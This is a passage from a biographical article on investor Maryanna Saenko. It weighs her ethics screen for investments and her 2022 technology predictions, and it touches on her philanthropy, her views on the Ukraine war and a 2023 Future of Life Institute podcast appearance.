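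The wording also leaves out products that harm someone other than the user, such as weapons. Saenko also says companies should not be "extractive" to the environment, but that condition doesn't cover weapons either. The firm doesn't appear to publish which companies it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell how often the test changes a decision.

### Her views on technology

Many of Saenko's recorded opinions come from a quick-fire round on The Full Ratchet in 2022. She chose "job creator" over "job destroyer" for autonomous robots and gave no reasons. She invests in robotics companies, so she has a financial interest in that answer.

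She expected alternative proteins, such as plant-based meat and meat grown from cells, to become mainstream in eight years, or around 2030. Halfway through that period, this looks unlikely. Plant-based products still make up only about 1% of American retail meat sales, and several states have banned the sale of meat grown from cells. Future Ventures has invested in Better Meat, which makes a meat substitute from fungi.

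She did better on gene editing. She predicted "a CRISPR future", referring to the main gene-editing tool, and thought American regulators would approve individual treatments for severe diseases rather than whole types of therapy at once. They approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in December 2023.

Saenko had doubts about NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something such as an image. She compared them to Tamagotchis, the electronic toy pets of the 1990s, and thought they would be useful only in niches. She did like that artists could use them to earn a share of every resale. Large marketplaces later made those payments optional, so artists lost much of that benefit.

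When the host asked whether space or the metaverse would be the next frontier, she said "probably the metaverse", but that she was "deeply averse" to it. Virtual worlds have since been used far less than their backers hoped. She thought that environments built around collecting points would make people less happy, an objection that resembles the human frailty test. She also said that children with too much screen time struggle to read facial expressions and are more anxious, though research on this is more mixed than she suggested.

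She thought regenerative agriculture, which aims to rebuild soil, could do a lot of good for the climate and had received too little support. She had invested in a company that aims to produce cattle with no net carbon emissions by planning where they graze, so that the soil stores more carbon. Scientists dispute how far this can work, because cattle keep emitting methane while soil takes up less carbon each year as it approaches its limit.

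### Ethics, philanthropy and AI

Saenko connects her investments in energy with the war in Ukraine, where her extended family lives. In 2022 she said that the war resulted partly from the world's dependence on states that sell oil and gas, and that countries should be able to produce their own clean energy. She urged technology companies to stop operating in Russia. She recommended donating to the aid organisations World Central Kitchen and CARE because they help people in places that no longer get news coverage.

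The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and other powerful technologies, interviewed her on its podcast on 27 April 2023. The 78-minute episode, *Maryanna Saenko on Venture Capital, Philanthropy, and Ethical Technology*, is mostly about investing, including whether founders need to be overconfident and how long investors should wait for results. About five minutes are on what philanthropy could learn from venture capital, nearly five on technology that exploits human weaknesses, a little over six on AI, and less than two on funding ethics research. The episode ends with a discussion of whether philosophy is useful.

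Little has been published about her views on AI risk. In her two 2022 interviews she discussed AI only as a tool, for example in Faeth's cancer treatments. SynBioBeta listed her as a speaker at its May 2025 conference and gave her interests as robotics, quantum computing, climate, synthetic biology, aerospace and food, but not AI.
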